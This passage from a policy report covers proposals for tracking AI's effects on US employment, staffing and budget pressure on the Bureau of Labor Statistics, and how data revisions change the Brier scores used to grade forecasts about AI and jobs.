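- The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* would let AI companies and their customers voluntarily submit summaries of how people use AI. The data would have to be at least 91 days old, which rules out a fast alarm. The bill would also set up a working group on publishing data by age and occupation together, which researchers need for studying young workers.
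- The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* would look for ways to give researchers more access to individual records. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, it would also require employers to say in mass-layoff notices whether AI was a substantial factor and to estimate its share of the job losses. Such notices come before the layoffs, so they could be early, but they would miss hiring freezes and rely on employers' own explanations. The bill also calls for a study of rapid aid for workers affected by AI.

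The table sorts the main proposals by what they would improve.

| Proposal | Faster detection? | Better evidence on the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly hires and departures by occupation | Yes, if enough employers reply | Yes |
| New-hire directory combined with workforce data | Yes | Somewhat |
| Larger household-survey sample | Slightly | Slightly |
| Occupation in state wage records | For small groups, not for the national total | Yes |
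| AI questions in household and business surveys | No | Yes |
| Usage data from AI companies | No | Yes |
| AI's role in layoff notices | For large layoffs only | Weak |

Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so the larger household sample would help less than its size suggests. A sample 10 percent larger has about 5 percent less error, and halving the error takes four times as many households. Monthly questions about workers' own use of AI may be better value. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes three such questions, which would let researchers compare users and non-users in the same survey without guessing exposure from job titles. But the two groups may differ in other ways, so the comparison would not establish whether AI caused any difference in their outcomes, as the foundation acknowledges.

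Progress has been slow. According to GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan directed the Labor Department to create an AI Workforce Research Hub to study AI's effects on the labor market. More than a year later, Beech still described the hub as planned. In the 2026 budget, Congress told the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track job losses and gains from AI.

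### Pressure on the statistical agency

BLS has to take on this work with fewer people. Pierson, Bowen and colleagues (2026) report in *2026 Midyear Update* that the agency's staff fell by about a fifth, from 2,321 in the 2024 fiscal year to 1,846 in July 2026. Its budget, adjusted for inflation, is also about a fifth smaller than in 2009. The household survey's response rate fell to a record low of 64 percent in November 2025, with replies from about 38,000 of the 60,000 households, so some of the money for a larger sample would only make up for missing replies. BLS is also changing its state-level turnover statistics from monthly to yearly, which will make a local hiring freeze harder to spot.

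Congress gave BLS $708.5 million for the 2026 fiscal year. For 2027, the administration requested $668.0 million, while the House bill would provide $716.5 million, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). The Friends of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), a group led in part by two former commissioners, asked for $754 million. The group also wants BLS to be able to spend its money until it runs out, so that the bureau can keep working during a government shutdown. That change could prevent another data gap like the one in October 2025, and would help an early-warning system more directly than most of the AI bills.

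The independence of the BLS also matters, because an alarm is of little use if people suspect tampering with the data. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career BLS economist, as commissioner by 51 votes to 47 in August 2026, a year after Trump fired McEntarfer (Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). The administration has also proposed moving the agency to the Commerce Department, but a budget deal in January kept it in the Labor Department for 2026.

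In *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026) estimate that preserving trust in official statistics is worth about $25 for every $1 of the agency's budget. They measured how much economic policy uncertainty rose after the firing, then estimated how much such a rise would harm the economy. They call the result a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it is fragile because it rests on a single event. The firing also came on the same day as a very weak jobs report with large revisions, which could have raised uncertainty on its own.

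### Scoring forecasts about AI and jobs

Forecasts can help set the starting odds in Bayes' rule, but only if people can later check which forecasters were right. The answer to a question such as "Will US employers add jobs in December 2025?" depends on which BLS estimate is used. BLS first reported a gain of 50,000 jobs, but by December 2026 it had revised that to a loss of 17,000.

The choice of vintage, or which release of the data is used, can reverse the ranking of forecasters. Suppose one forecaster gave an 80 percent chance of a gain and another gave 30 percent. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the initial release shows a gain, the first forecaster scores 0.04 and the second scores 0.49. If a later revision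 turns that gain into a loss, their scores become 0.64 and 0.09.

| Forecast chance of a gain | Score on the first release (+50,000) | Score on the revised figure (−17,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

If the second forecaster had expected AI to hold back hiring, the first release would have counted against that view and the revised figure would have supported it. Neither result would show whether AI was responsible, but a careless choice of which release to use could still make one side of the debate look much better informed.

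If a forecasting question is scored on "the latest figure", the answer depends on the day someone checks. Ahmed recommends fixing the scoring date in advance and timestamping each forecast before the data come out. For payrolls, a question could ask for the seasonally adjusted change in December 2027, scored once on the first release in January 2028 and again on the benchmarked figure in February 2029. The early score gives quick feedback but also rewards forecasters for predicting BLS's errors, so the later score is a better test of what happened to jobs.

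Forecasts about exposed occupations should also name the version of the exposure measure and, for private payroll data, the method and the set of firms. Otherwise a change of method, like the one in the ADP study, could determine which forecast is judged correct.
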